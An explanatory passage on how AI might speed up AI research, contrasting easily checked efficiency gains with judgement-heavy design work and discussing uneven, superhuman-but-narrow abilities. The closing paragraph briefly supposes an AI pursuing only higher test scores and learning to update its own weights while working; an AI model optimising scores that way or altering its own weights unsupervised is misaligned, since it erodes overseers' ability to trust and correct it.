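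Some parts of AI research are easier to check than others. It is easy to check whether a program runs more efficiently on a chip, but such gains soon reach a limit. A program that already uses half of the chip's capacity can at most double its speed. New model designs have brought much larger gains, but they are expensive to test and depend more on judgement. If AI helped only with the first kind of improvement, progress would speed up for a while and then be limited by how fast people could supply the second. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt.

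Ord makes the related point that greater efficiency may not be enough, because even unlimited computation might not make today's kinds of model good at work where nobody can score the answers. The software level $A$ could then rise enormously while some abilities stayed below the human level. Such an AI would be superhuman at programming and mathematics but would not meet the every-task reading of "human level".

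It is hard to say how long that unevenness would last, because a narrow improvement can have broad effects. An AI trying only to raise its test scores might discover how to learn from far fewer examples, or how to update its weights safely while it works. Cunningham and colleagues give this as one way narrow progress could quickly become general.
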